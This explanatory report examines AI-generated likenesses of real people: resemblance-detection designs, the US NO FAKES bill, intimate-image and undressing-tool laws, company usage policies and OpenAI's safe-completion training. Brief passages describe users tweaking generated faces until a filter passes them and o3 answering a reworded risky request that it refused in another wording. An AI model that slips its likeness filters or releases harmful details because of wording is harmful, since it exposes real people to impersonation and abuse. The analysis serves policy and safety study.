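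The check works only if the permitted voice is acceptable. Google's podcast host could pass every time and still sound like David Greene. The check also suits products with a fixed set of speakers much better than products that invent characters. An audiobook tool that creates a new voice for each character can't compare them all with a list of permitted voices, and an image generator asked for a crowd has the same problem with faces.

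The table compares the four designs.

| Design | What it compares the output with | Whom it can protect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gallery | Stored pictures or recordings of famous people | People on the list | Private people are missing |
| Vision-language judge | What the model learnt in training | People the model recognises | Its errors are hard to measure |
| Enrolment | Pictures or recordings that people submit | People who sign up | It collects biometric data |
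| Permitted voices | The voice the product should be using | Anyone, unless a permitted voice already resembles them | It suits only fixed voices |

### Where people and software disagree

The resemblance test depends on what an audience recognises, so a company using software to measure resemblance needs to know when the results differ from the audience's judgement. Grother concludes that software is far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, hurried or untrained. He estimates that a person can remember about 5,000 faces, while the size of a software gallery is limited only by the computers.

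Even experts vary in how accurately they match faces. Grother cites a 2018 experiment by Phillips and colleagues in which people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Professional face examiners did about as well as "super-recognisers", people with an unusual natural talent for recognising faces. Accuracy varied widely within every group, and four of the groups included somebody with a perfect score. A company that hires two reviewers to check flagged pictures could therefore get very different results from each.

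But Grother thinks people may do better than software with faces they know well. This exception matters because the relevant audience usually knows the person. Fans have watched an actor for hundreds of hours, and classmates see each other every day. We can infer little from the software's excellent results with strangers about whether it would notice what these viewers notice. People may also be better at telling twins apart and at ruling out a match from one small feature, such as a mole that appears in only one picture.

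Some direct evidence shows that people and software can disagree about whether faces match. Mai and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Kang and colleagues altered faces and found that people's judgements of identity diverged from the software's similarity scores. The study used older editing methods without deep learning, so the gap could be larger or smaller for today's generators. The people who inspected synthetic faces for Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also rejected some pairs that software had matched.

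By contrast, Singh and colleagues found that people still recognised some content after software no longer detected it. They showed 35 computer science students 18 original pictures and 18 edited ones, never both versions of the same picture. The students recognised the restricted content in about 96 per cent of judgements of the originals and 15 per cent of judgements of the edited pictures. The second figure falls to 10 per cent if vague answers such as "superhero" are excluded.

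Those figures cover weapons, nudity and cartoon characters as well as public figures, so we can't compare them directly with the celebrity detector's scores of zero. The students may also have been the wrong judges for some pictures. Many of their failures to recognise an original were "unsure" answers from students who didn't know the subject, and so couldn't judge whether an edited picture still resembled it.

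People also recognise each other by more than the face. Forensic researchers have identified people in photographs by their tattoos, skin marks, knuckle creases and the veins in their hands. Mai and colleagues say it is unclear whether these features are reliable in synthetic images. A generator might copy a real man's distinctive tattoo onto an invented man, and the real man's friends might recognise it at once even if a face comparison found no match. It might also add a random mole to a good likeness, which could make software or a careful examiner reject the match, though a casual viewer would still see the resemblance.

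A user can deliberately exploit these differences. Grother describes people who alter their appearance to lower their similarity score and avoid detection. An advertiser could do the same with a generated image of an actor, changing small details until the filter accepted it but customers still recognized the actor. The low score would then be poor evidence that the image didn't identify anyone.

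Researchers could choose a better threshold by testing when an actor's fans recognise the actor in generated faces. They could generate several hundred faces with a wide range of similarity scores against the actor, mix them with faces based on nobody, and ask the fans to name anyone they recognised. They could then find the score at which half the fans named the actor. That score would probably vary by actor, audience and program, so a single threshold would still protect some people better than others.

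## How recent laws divide the work between the two tests

Legislators often combine the two tests, using resemblance to define what a law covers and somebody's state of mind to decide who is liable. For example, a fake video of a singer may count as a replica of her whatever its maker intended, but the operator of the website hosting it is liable only after learning about the video. Legislators haven't told companies how high a similarity score must be for a face to count as recognisable.

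US states are increasingly imposing civil and criminal liability for AI content that replicates a person's identity, according to the law firm Wiley's *Is This Real?* (2026). The NO FAKES bill in Congress shows in unusual detail how one law can combine the two tests.

### What counts as a replica under the NO FAKES bill

Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts the current version of the bill, introduced on 20 May 2026, as the fourth in roughly three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously on 18 June, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate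 floor* (2026) reported. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would give everyone the right to authorise the use of their digital replica. It defines a replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" in which a person's voice or appearance is "readily identifiable". The definition covers works in which the person did not actually perform or appear, and real performances whose fundamental character has been materially altered.

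This definition does not depend on intent. The picture is a replica in case A, where the user names an actor and gets that actor's likeness, and equally in case B, where the user asks for "a middle-aged detective" and gets a recognisable actor. In case C, where the user names somebody and gets a different face, the picture is not a replica of the person named.

Because the definition requires a highly realistic likeness, it excludes most outputs that only evoke a person, such as a cartoon penguin with a chat-show host's glasses and greeting. It also leaves out names, so it wouldn't help the writer who found apparently AI-generated books for sale under her name. It doesn't specify who must be able to identify the person, which matters a great deal when a schoolgirl's classmates would recognise her at once but strangers wouldn't.

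The bill creates liability only if somebody displays a replica, distributes it or otherwise makes it available to the public, so making one for a private birthday card doesn't create liability. The committee also reworded several clauses to refer to unauthorised *use* of a replica instead of an unauthorised replica. This makes it clearer that an actor who agreed to a replica for a film could object if the studio used it to sell insurance.

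### What each party has to know

Liability depends on knowledge, and the bill requires different knowledge from different parties.

| Whom the claim is against | What the claimant must show about their knowledge |
|---|---|
| A platform, for something a user uploaded | It received a valid notice or a court order, or deliberately avoided receiving one |
| Anyone else who publishes a replica | They knew that it was a replica and that the use was unauthorised, or deliberately avoided knowing |
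| A company that offers a prohibited tool | It knew that the tool was of the prohibited kind, or deliberately avoided knowing |
| Anyone, for punitive damages | They acted wilfully, and with malice, fraud, knowledge that they were breaking the law, or deliberate avoidance of that knowledge |

Suppose the café chain puts its poster on its website. If the designer asked for the actor, or recognised the actor and used the picture anyway, the chain would be liable. It would have to pay $25,000 or the actor's losses plus the profits from the use, whichever is greater. The chain would not be liable if the designer searched for the face and found nothing, or failed to notice the likeness. The result is less certain if a colleague said the face looked like somebody famous and the designer didn't check, because that could be carelessness or wilful blindness.

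If the actor then complains, the chain can escape liability by removing the picture as soon as is practical. But the actor's letter proves only that the actor sees a likeness. If the chain's managers study the face and honestly don't see one, it is debatable whether they have actual knowledge that the picture is a replica.

A platform can rely less on that argument, because a valid notice meets the knowledge requirement even if the platform's staff see no likeness. If the platform leaves the video up and a court later finds that it was an unauthorised replica, the platform is liable. But it owes only the claimant's actual damages if it had registered an agent to receive notices and had an objectively reasonable belief that the video wasn't a replica.

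The bill also partly removes companies' incentive to avoid looking for likenesses. A company that voluntarily uses a tool to remove content doesn't gain actual knowledge of a particular violation just by using it, so it could run a face-matching filter on its own site without becoming liable for every match its staff didn't examine. Platforms that host uploads have even less reason to avoid looking, since their liability depends on notices and court orders.

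### Coincidental likenesses

A publisher who does not know about a likeness is protected only until somebody points it out. Under a separate rule in the bill, a publisher is not liable for a "purely coincidental" likeness if the real person has not achieved public recognition, or if their voice or appearance has no commercial value. A film star could therefore force an advertiser to withdraw a face that resembled the star by chance, but an unknown person could not.

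This rule distinguishes coincidence from unnoticed copying, though only for people who aren't famous. If a model reproduces a photograph of an unknown man who once modelled an apron for a shopping site, the resemblance isn't coincidental. He would have a claim against a publisher who knew about the resemblance and kept publishing the image. He might struggle to prove the copying, because usually only the developer can check whether his photograph was in the training data. The bill doesn't specify who must prove that a resemblance is coincidental. The rule is worded as a limit on liability, which suggests that the publisher must, but an ordinary publisher can't inspect the training data either.

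Treating unknown people differently makes practical sense because one invented face may resemble thousands of them, and if each could object, publishing any face would be hard.

But commercial value is a poor measure of how much a person's likeness matters to them. Suppose a generated face in an advertisement for a gambling site happens to look exactly like a village teacher, and all her pupils' parents recognise her. Under the rule on coincidence, she would have no claim, however embarrassing the picture was. The rule illustrates a concern Rothman raised in her 2024 lecture. She criticised proposals to model digital replica laws on copyright, arguing that a market-focused approach is wrong for rights in a person's identity.

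Rothman also worried that people could lose control of their identities by transferring the rights to somebody else. The 2026 bill does more to prevent this. A living person couldn't assign the right, even in bankruptcy, and a licence could last no more than ten years, or five for a child. Licences under a union contract that addresses digital replicas would be exempt from those limits.

The rule would also give David Greene a stronger position than most people who hear themselves in an AI voice. Even if Google's account is true and the likeness between him and NotebookLM's host is a coincidence, that wouldn't be a defence if listeners can readily identify the voice as his, because he has public recognition and his voice presumably has commercial value. He would still have to show that Google knew the voice was a replica of him, and Google could reply that it knew only of an actor who had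 agreed to be recorded. The bill would also apply only to conduct after its enactment.

### Speech, notices and the Copyright Office's version

The bill excludes uses in news, biography, commentary and parody, as well as fleeting or negligible uses. Most of these exclusions depend on what the work is about. But a documentary loses its protection if the replica gives the audience the false impression that the person really took part. A label is no defence to an infringing use, because the person is still recognisable.

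Critics think the notice system will suppress lawful speech anyway. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argued in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

The procedure partly supports that concern. To have a video removed, a claimant needs an electronic signature and a statement of good-faith belief. To have it restored, the person who posted it must sign before a notary, provide contact details that will be passed to the claimant, and swear under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. The platform can then choose to restore the video, but must wait at least 14 days. An anonymous satirist would have to give up anonymity, and a joke about current news would be out of date by the time the video was restored.

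The rule on reasonable belief reduces what a platform owes if the platform reasonably thought a video wasn't a replica, but not if it reasonably thought the video was a parody. A cautious platform will therefore remove obvious replicas of politicians even when the parody exclusion probably applies.

Supporters can point to the penalties for false notices. Anybody who knowingly misrepresents a video as an unauthorised replica would owe at least $25,000 per notice, and failing to consider the exclusions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. These penalties should deter a film studio's lawyers, but they may do less to deter somebody who has no money or who sincerely believes that a video satirising them isn't satire.

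The bill resembles the US Copyright Office's 2024 recommendation, which would also protect everyone and impose liability for knowing distribution. Wolff, Sholder and Safran (2025) explain in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* that the Office wanted to shield platforms from liability if they promptly remove a replica after an effective notice.

The Office's recommendation and the bill treat realism differently. According to Wolff and colleagues, the recommendation covers replicas that the public couldn't distinguish from authentic depictions. It therefore requires both identification and deception, since viewers must recognise the person and be unable to tell that the depiction is fake. The bill requires a highly realistic likeness, but not one that anyone could mistake for a real recording. A flawless digital Elvis on stage in 2026 would meet the bill's realism requirement, even though everyone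 in the audience knows that Elvis is dead.

The Office also recommended a flexible framework for balancing the right against free speech. It noted that American courts already use at least five balancing tests in this area, with conflicting results. The bill's list of exclusions is more predictable but less flexible, and a court could still find that the First Amendment protects something the list omits.

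Finally, the Office wanted federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further. The bill would instead displace state claims about digital replicas in expressive works, except for claims that existed by 2 January 2025 and state laws on sexual or election-related replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act was enacted in 2024, early enough for the first exception. A new state law protecting the village teacher from coincidental likenesses in films would probably be displaced.

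### Consent and intimate images

The bill's exclusions for news, satire and biography don't apply to sexually explicit replicas. Separate criminal laws also cover intimate images made or shared without the consent of the person depicted. The legal survey by Mai and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is a useful guide to these laws.

In England and Wales, the Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended in 2023, makes it an offence to share or threaten to share an intimate image. Sharing is an offence if the person shown did not consent and the sharer did not reasonably believe that they had. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 extended the law to creating an intimate image without consent. The law applies equally to photographs and synthetic images.

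A legislature could instead require a motive, such as a wish to humiliate the person. The best argument for this is that a criminal conviction is a serious punishment, and we usually reserve those for people who meant harm. A boy of 18 who forwards a picture because his friends did is less wicked than a man who sends it to his former partner's employer, and a motive requirement would keep the boy out of court.

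Many people who share these pictures don't want to hurt anyone. Some want money, some want to impress their friends, and some would much rather the woman never found out. A law that required a wish to humiliate would not cover any of them, though she would suffer just as much when her colleagues saw the picture. It would also help defendants who say they were joking, which is hard to disprove.

A rule based on consent avoids most of these problems because it depends on whether the person in the picture agreed, so a prosecutor needn't prove the defendant's motive. A standard of reasonable belief still allows for honest mistakes. For example, a photographer's assistant might publish a picture after seeing a convincing signed release that turned out to be forged. A belief in consent wouldn't be reasonable if its only basis was that the woman had once posted pictures of herself in a swimsuit.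 The 18-year-old boy could be guilty under this rule, but a court can consider his age and motive at sentencing.

The consent rule is harder to apply if the defendant didn't know that the image showed a real person. Suppose a man shares a wholly synthetic nude that happens to look like a nurse in another city. He can't have had any view about whether she consented, because he didn't think the image showed anyone real. He seems to be guilty if the law requires only that he lacked a reasonable belief in consent, but innocent if the prosecution must show that he had reason to think a real woman had not consented. The second result is fairer, and it means that a consent rule relies on target intent, or at least on knowing that the image shows a real person, even when it ignores harmful intent.

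In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to distribute non-consensual intimate images, but not to create or possess them. A man who makes a fake intimate image of a colleague and shows it to nobody may therefore commit an offence in England but not under this federal law, though US state laws vary.

The argument for covering creation is that the colleague loses control over her image as soon as it exists, and a leak or a stolen phone can spread it. The argument against is that the police would have to investigate what people do alone on their computers. The resemblance test is also hard to apply to creation, because if the maker is the only viewer, no independent audience can recognise her, and he already knows whom he had in mind. The prosecution may therefore have to rely on his target intent to show whom the image depicts.

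The act also requires platforms to respond to a valid removal request within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements. A removal rule can apply regardless of the uploader's motive, since deleting a picture doesn't punish anyone.

These rules increasingly protect people who don't appear in any gallery of celebrities. Mai and colleagues cite a study of sexual deepfakes on the message board 4chan in which 55.8 per cent of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research. The studies may have sampled different communities, so the rise is hard to measure exactly, but a celebrity filter would miss most of the targets in the 4chan study.

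### When only the software adds the harm

The intent to depict a particular person and the intent to cause harm can belong to different parties, or to nobody. Suppose a fan gives a video generator a concert photograph of a named singer and asks for a clip of her dancing at a festival. The generator returns a clip of her undressed, though the fan didn't request that.

The fan had target intent, since he named the singer and supplied her picture, but he did not intend to degrade her. If he deletes the clip, he seems to have done nothing wrong. If he posts it, he does so after seeing what it shows, and his innocent request no longer excuses him. A rule based only on the request could not distinguish posting the clip from deleting it. Under a rule that treated target intent as proof of bad intent, he would be at fault before he had done anything with the clip.

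The singer will probably care more about the company. It didn't choose her, and it may not have wanted its product to undress anyone. But if it knew from its own tests that the model sometimes did this, we would blame it for releasing the model without a safeguard. The wording of laws about tools therefore matters a lot, because carelessness wouldn't violate a law that requires the company to have intended such images.

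### Purpose, design and function

Some recent laws apply to the tool itself, so authorities can act before anyone uses it. Mai and colleagues cite an estimate that websites for undressing people in photographs attract more than 40 million unique visitors a month. The laws they describe define a forbidden tool by its maker's purpose, its design or what it does. The table applies these definitions to a general photo editor that has many ordinary uses, but whose owner knows it will also undress people in photographs if a user asks.

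| Law | What makes a tool unlawful | The general photo editor |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025) | Somebody develops or distributes it with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | Almost certainly lawful |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026 (England and Wales) | Its maker intended it to produce such material; capability isn't enough | Probably lawful |
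| Tennessee HB 0769 | It is designed for the purpose of creating child sexual abuse material, and somebody knowingly makes, holds or distributes it | Probably lawful |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | It lets users undress an identifiable person in an image, or does so for them | Unlawful, unless using it takes substantial individual skill |

The Texas rule is the narrowest because of the word "sole". A product with any real second use would seem to fall outside it, much as any second purpose could excuse the use of a portrait under a strict reading of Japan's Pink Lady judgment. The wording would let the owner of a site for undressing people in photos add a button that removes red-eye and argue that the site is a photo editor, though a sensible judge would treat the button as a pretext.

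A design rule relies less on what the maker privately wanted, because an investigator can examine the menus, default settings and training data. Yet design is usually evidence of purpose, which is why Mai and colleagues group the Tennessee law with the English and Texan ones. A tool can also be dangerous without anyone having designed it to be, and the generator that undressed the singer would probably fall under neither kind of rule.

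Minnesota's rule could apply to that generator, because the service undressed an identifiable person for a user, though a court would have to decide whether the rule applies when the user never asked for this. The rule also covers advertising such a service. Its exemption for skilled work protects traditional editing software, which an artist could use to paint the same picture by hand. This is slightly odd, because a lawful program and an unlawful one could produce identical pictures, and the only difference would be how hard the user had to work. But ease of use is a large part of the problem, since few schoolchildren can paint a convincing nude of a classmate and many could make one by pressing a button.

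A rule about function also covers products that never advertise what they can do. In one study described by Mai and colleagues, researchers requested nude images from 155 face-swapping services, and 70 per cent produced them. Many of those companies could truthfully say they had built their service for another purpose.

The disadvantage is that a company may be liable for a function it didn't know about. It can reduce that risk by testing its product, but testing for child sexual abuse material could itself be a crime. The Crime and Policing Act includes a defence for organisations that the government authorises to run such tests, but Mai and colleagues say it is not yet in operation. The United States has no equivalent. It seems unfair to punish a company for failing to find something it could not lawfully look for, so a strict rule about function needs a legal way to test.

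The NO FAKES bill defines forbidden tools more narrowly than Minnesota does. It would cover a product only if it was designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", had little other commercial use, or was marketed for that purpose. These conditions resemble the inducement and tailoring that the Supreme Court required in *Cox*, an internet piracy case. Suppliers of other tools would not be liable for replicas their users publish.

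An add-on model that produces one actor's voice could easily fall within this definition, and so might an app that offers a catalogue of named celebrities without their permission. But an app that can copy any voice its users upload doesn't identify a particular person, so it would probably be lawful unless the company advertised it with somebody's name. The bill would therefore give a tool that can imitate everyone more protection than a tool that can imitate one person. This is reasonable for a general image generator with thousands of uses, but less so for a cheap cloning app whose main customers are fraudsters who choose which voices to copy.

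### Proving what a tool is for

Mai and colleagues report that nobody has been prosecuted under the English and American rules on generators, so nobody knows how much evidence of intent a court will require. Advertisements, file names and the forum where somebody shared the tool could all help prove intent. But investigators may seize a computer that holds only the model, with no prompts or pictures to show how its owner used it.

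In that situation they would have to infer the purpose from the model. Mai and colleagues discuss two measurements that might help:

- propensity, meaning how readily the model produces unlawful material compared with other content;
- uplift, meaning how much easier the model makes it to produce such material than existing tools do.

Tests of propensity and uplift would both separate a specialised model from a general one better than a simple test of capability, since many general models can produce explicit pictures. Neither is ready for use in court, because researchers developed the existing measures of propensity mainly for language models, and an experiment on uplift would require people to make illegal images.

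Even a reliable measurement wouldn't show what the maker intended. A model may have a high propensity because its developer carelessly trained it on whatever data was available. Somebody could also assemble a harmful system from components that don't produce such images on their own. Each supplier could then truthfully say that their part had an innocent purpose, and the best evidence of intent would be that one person had put the parts together.

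### Proving that the person is real

Under the laws on adult intimate images, there is an offence only if the image identifies a real person. By contrast, England and Wales prohibit child sexual abuse material even if it depicts no real child. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 2002 that wholly synthetic images of this kind are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child.

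Mai and colleagues imagine that police find a synthetic intimate image where possessing one is illegal, and can't tell whether the woman in it exists. If the image was made from a photograph of a real woman, it may contain her likeness for that reason alone. If it is wholly synthetic, the face may partly match a real person's or match nobody's, and no official guidance specifies how close the resemblance must be. It is also unclear whether an automated tool must reach the same decision as a human investigator, and how to identify someone whose face is hidden.

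Investigators can more easily identify the person in an image when a woman comes forward, because they can compare it with her. Without a complainant, they have to search for a match among everyone the image might depict, and a large enough set of photos will nearly always include a stranger who looks similar. If they treat the best match as the victim, they could tell a woman about a sexual image that has nothing to do with her.

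Evidence of whom the defendant meant to depict can help establish identity, although the law formally treats identity as a fact about the picture. If the file bears a colleague's name and sits in a folder of photographs copied from her social media, the defendant clearly had her in mind, and a moderate likeness that might prove nothing on its own becomes much more convincing.

This reasoning can go too far. If someone prompts an image model with the name of a neighbour it hasn't learnt to depict, it will often produce a face that looks nothing like hers. The file name would prove that he wanted a picture of her, but the picture wouldn't show her. Prosecuting him for an image of her would extend a law about depicting people to cover wanting to depict them. The case would be different if he attached her name to the picture and sent it to people who knew her, since they would take it to be her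 whatever the face looked like.

A model trained on one person raises a similar problem before anybody has seen a picture. Suppose a woman finds that a model-sharing site hosts a file whose name and description suggest it generates intimate images of her. The site could check by running the model and comparing the results with her photograph, but that would create the images she wants to prevent.

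Researchers are looking for ways to check the stored numbers instead. Existing methods can detect that a model specialises in a category of harmful content, but detecting that it specialises in one person remains an open problem. Some evidence suggests that a small add-on file retains enough information to reconstruct part of what it learnt about a face. Investigators might also want to show that a model learnt from sexual images as well as from the woman's photographs, but Mai and colleagues know of no reliable way to do this.

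Until such methods exist, a site can act on the name and description alone. It would sometimes remove a harmless file that an actress had made of herself, and miss a harmful one with a meaningless name. A mistaken removal is easy to correct if the actress can prove who she is, but a criminal court needs better evidence than a file's name, because anyone could have typed it.

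## How developers write, train and enforce the rule

An AI company can ban likenesses that the law allows, and it can refuse a request or close an account without proving anything to a judge. It sets its rule through its written policy, how it trains the model, and what its filters and reviewers block, and it can use a different test in each.

### What the policies forbid

The table sorts clauses from six companies' rules: OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Midjourney's *Community Guidelines*, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), and the safeguards described in *Safety* by the voice company ElevenLabs. SpaceXSI's policy is the current version of xAI's policy for its chatbot Grok.

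| Company | What the clause or safeguard covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Undisclosed impersonation "in order to deceive" | Purpose |
| Google | Using biometrics without legally required consent | Consent |
| Anthropic | Impersonating someone to mislead an audience about where content came from | Purpose |
| Anthropic | Content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate | Appearance |
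| OpenAI | Using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Likeness, consent and likely confusion |
| SpaceXSI | "Deceptively impersonating a real person" | Probably purpose |
| SpaceXSI | Undressing a real person in a picture | Likeness |
| Midjourney | Pictures of real people that "could be used to harass" | Likeness and foreseeable harm |
| ElevenLabs | Cloning a celebrity's voice | Likeness |
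| ElevenLabs | Access to its professional cloning tool, which requires verification | Consent |

The user in case B, who asks for "a middle-aged detective" and gets a recognisable actor, doesn't break a rule against impersonating people in order to deceive. OpenAI's clause might still apply, because it doesn't mention what the user wanted. The actor hasn't consented, and viewers could mistake the picture for a photograph. The clause is close to a resemblance test, but it doesn't cover likenesses that nobody would think were real.

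Midjourney's clause would ban almost every realistic portrait if moderators read it literally, since a bully could use even a flattering picture to set up a fake dating profile. Moderators presumably ask how likely the harm is, so much of the rule depends on their judgement.

The policies also differ on parodies of politicians. Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", and Google may make exceptions for artistic work. OpenAI's likeness clause wouldn't cover an obvious caricature. Midjourney, however, bans "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures", as well as images for political campaigns. SpaceXSI forbids portraying someone "in a false light", which satire often does.

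ElevenLabs adopted a rule based on likeness after New Hampshire voters received a robocall in a fake Joe Biden voice in January 2024. GZERO Media's *hello yes this is scotts ai voice speaking* reports that a political ally of one of Biden's challengers had made it with ElevenLabs. The company already banned impersonating private people without consent and anything intended to cause harm. It closed the account and added a list of "no-go" voices, including those of candidates for US president and UK prime minister. There is a good case for blocking these voices without first establishing the user's purpose, because a fake candidate can mislead many voters before anyone finds out who made it or why.

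A policy can also treat lack of consent, harm and deception as separate grounds for a ban. The music company LANDR does this for intentional voice cloning in its *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services*, so a singer's permission wouldn't excuse a clone that the user meant to pass off as a real recording. LANDR also forbids users from impersonating political candidates, even with authorisation, and from typing any artist's name into a prompt. A request for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe" would break the rule on names whatever the song sounded like.

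A company can block an accidental likeness without treating the user as an offender. Anthropic tells users that a block doesn't by itself mean they have violated its policy, and Midjourney warns that a request may be forbidden even if it isn't blocked. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) counts an attempted violation as a violation "whether or not the attempt succeeds", so a user who tried to make a forbidden clone could lose their account even if the resulting voice didn't sound like any real person. ElevenLabs considers the purpose of the content when it reviews such cases.

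### Training a model on what it produces

Developers have usually trained language models to refuse requests that seem malicious and answer the others. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes the model's response depend too much on how a user words the request. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two differently worded requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering specification but refused the one that began "Tell me how to".

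Their alternative, safe-completion training, rewards a model for the safety and usefulness of its answer, so the model doesn't first have to decide whether the user is malicious. In the first of two stages, the researchers give a model a request together with OpenAI's written policy on the subject, and record its reasoning and answer. They then train the model on the same request, reasoning and answer without the policy, so that it learns to recall the rules itself. It learns to choose between a full answer, general information without usable details, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives.

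In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Other models score each answer for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is:

*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a safe alternative. These invented scores show how the formula works for a risky question.

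| Answer | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General advice with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A bare refusal gets little reward, so training encourages the model to offer something safe instead. But the last answer scores higher than the safe one above it, because its extra helpfulness outweighs the penalty for a small violation. The formula gives serious violations no reward but doesn't completely rule out minor ones.

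OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity, changing the test from whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing to whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A user can therefore get a broad overview of how car thieves work. Intent still matters when the user reveals it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even information it would normally give.

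#### What the comparison found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the first pair differed only in their safety training. The second pair was o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but also differed in many other ways. The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, generated four answers to each with every model, and had a reasoning model grade the answers. They classified each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use, which means it could serve a good or a bad purpose.

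In the matched pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Overall safety on the other two groups of prompts stayed about the same, though the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three groups, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. In the matched pair, both models were about equally safe on these prompts, but the one with safe-completion training was more helpful.

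Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale in the matched pair. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice gets at least one point more. The human reviews are better evidence because the reviewers judged the answers without seeing OpenAI's policy. Three to five people compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity.

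| Models compared | Safe answers | More helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: safe completion against refusal | 90% against 87% | 53% against 30% |
| GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | 90% against 85% | 56% against 32% |

The helpfulness figures don't add up to 100 per cent because the reviewers could call a tie. They also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

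Other researchers have tried to make refusals more useful while keeping the boundary between what a model refuses and what it answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers refusals towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

#### Why likenesses are different

OpenAI's evidence in this paper comes only from written answers, mostly to questions about illegal activity. It doesn't cover faces or voices, where the method would be harder to apply.

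The biggest obstacle is that an output doesn't show whether the person consented. A grader can recognise bomb instructions in an answer, but can't tell from a song whether Randy Travis agreed to the use of his voice. The authorised song and an unauthorised one could be identical, so a grader judging safety from the output alone would have to approve both or reject both.

It is also harder to give part of a likeness than part of a written answer. The answer can leave out the quantities and still teach a student some chemistry, but a face that viewers can't recognise is no use to someone who wants a picture of the prime minister. The closest equivalent is changing the style or the setting. A user who asks for a realistic picture of a mayor taking a bribe could get an obvious caricature, which still makes the joke but would be poor evidence in a smear campaign.

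Finally, the reward would depend on measuring resemblance, and face-matching software makes errors that viewers wouldn't. A generator trained to score well might learn to draw actors whom fans recognise immediately but the software misses. Training over millions of pictures would in effect search for such faces, so developers would need people to check some of the results.

### One message from many people

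A company can also consider users' intentions without guessing what any one of them wants. Anthropic advises its Claude models to picture everyone who might send the same message and choose the response that is best across the whole group. The model is then setting a policy for many people, so a refusal doesn't have to imply that the user is lying.

Take the 1,000 people who ask for a realistic picture of a mayor shaking hands with a man in a dark suit, of whom 30 plan to present it as proof of a bribe. If *p* is the share who would misuse it, *B* is the benefit to each honest user and *H* is the harm from each misuse, producing the picture does more good than harm when:

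(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*

Here *p* is 0.03, so the harm from each misuse would have to be less than about 32 times the benefit to each honest user. The next table assumes that the realistic picture gives an honest user 1 unit of benefit and does 100 units of harm when somebody misuses it. It assumes 0.6 units of benefit and 5 units of harm for a caricature.

| Response | Benefit to 970 honest users | Harm from 30 others | Total |
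|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic picture | 970 | 3,000 | −2,030 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricature | 582 | 150 | +432 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real value of *p* for most requests. The group also changes with the product, since an app for making election posters attracts different people from a homework assistant. The policy can change the group too. If one company allows the realistic picture and its competitors refuse it, people planning a smear will move to that company and *p* will rise.

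A more basic objection is that the calculation weighs the honest users' enjoyment against harm that falls entirely on the mayor. If the right at stake is control over one's own identity, as Rothman's account suggests, the slight amusement of 970 strangers can't override it. The argument is weaker for a mayor, whose public conduct everyone may discuss, than for a private person. A company could reflect this by giving more weight to harm to private people, or by never weighing some harms, such as a sexual fake, against users' enjoyment.

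### Permission in Sora 2

A company has less need to estimate what users intend if the person in the picture has agreed. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 let people create digital characters from their own appearance and voice. *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards on likeness & teens* (Mitchell, 2026) describes these characters as consent-based. Like enrolment, this approach can protect private people as well as celebrities.

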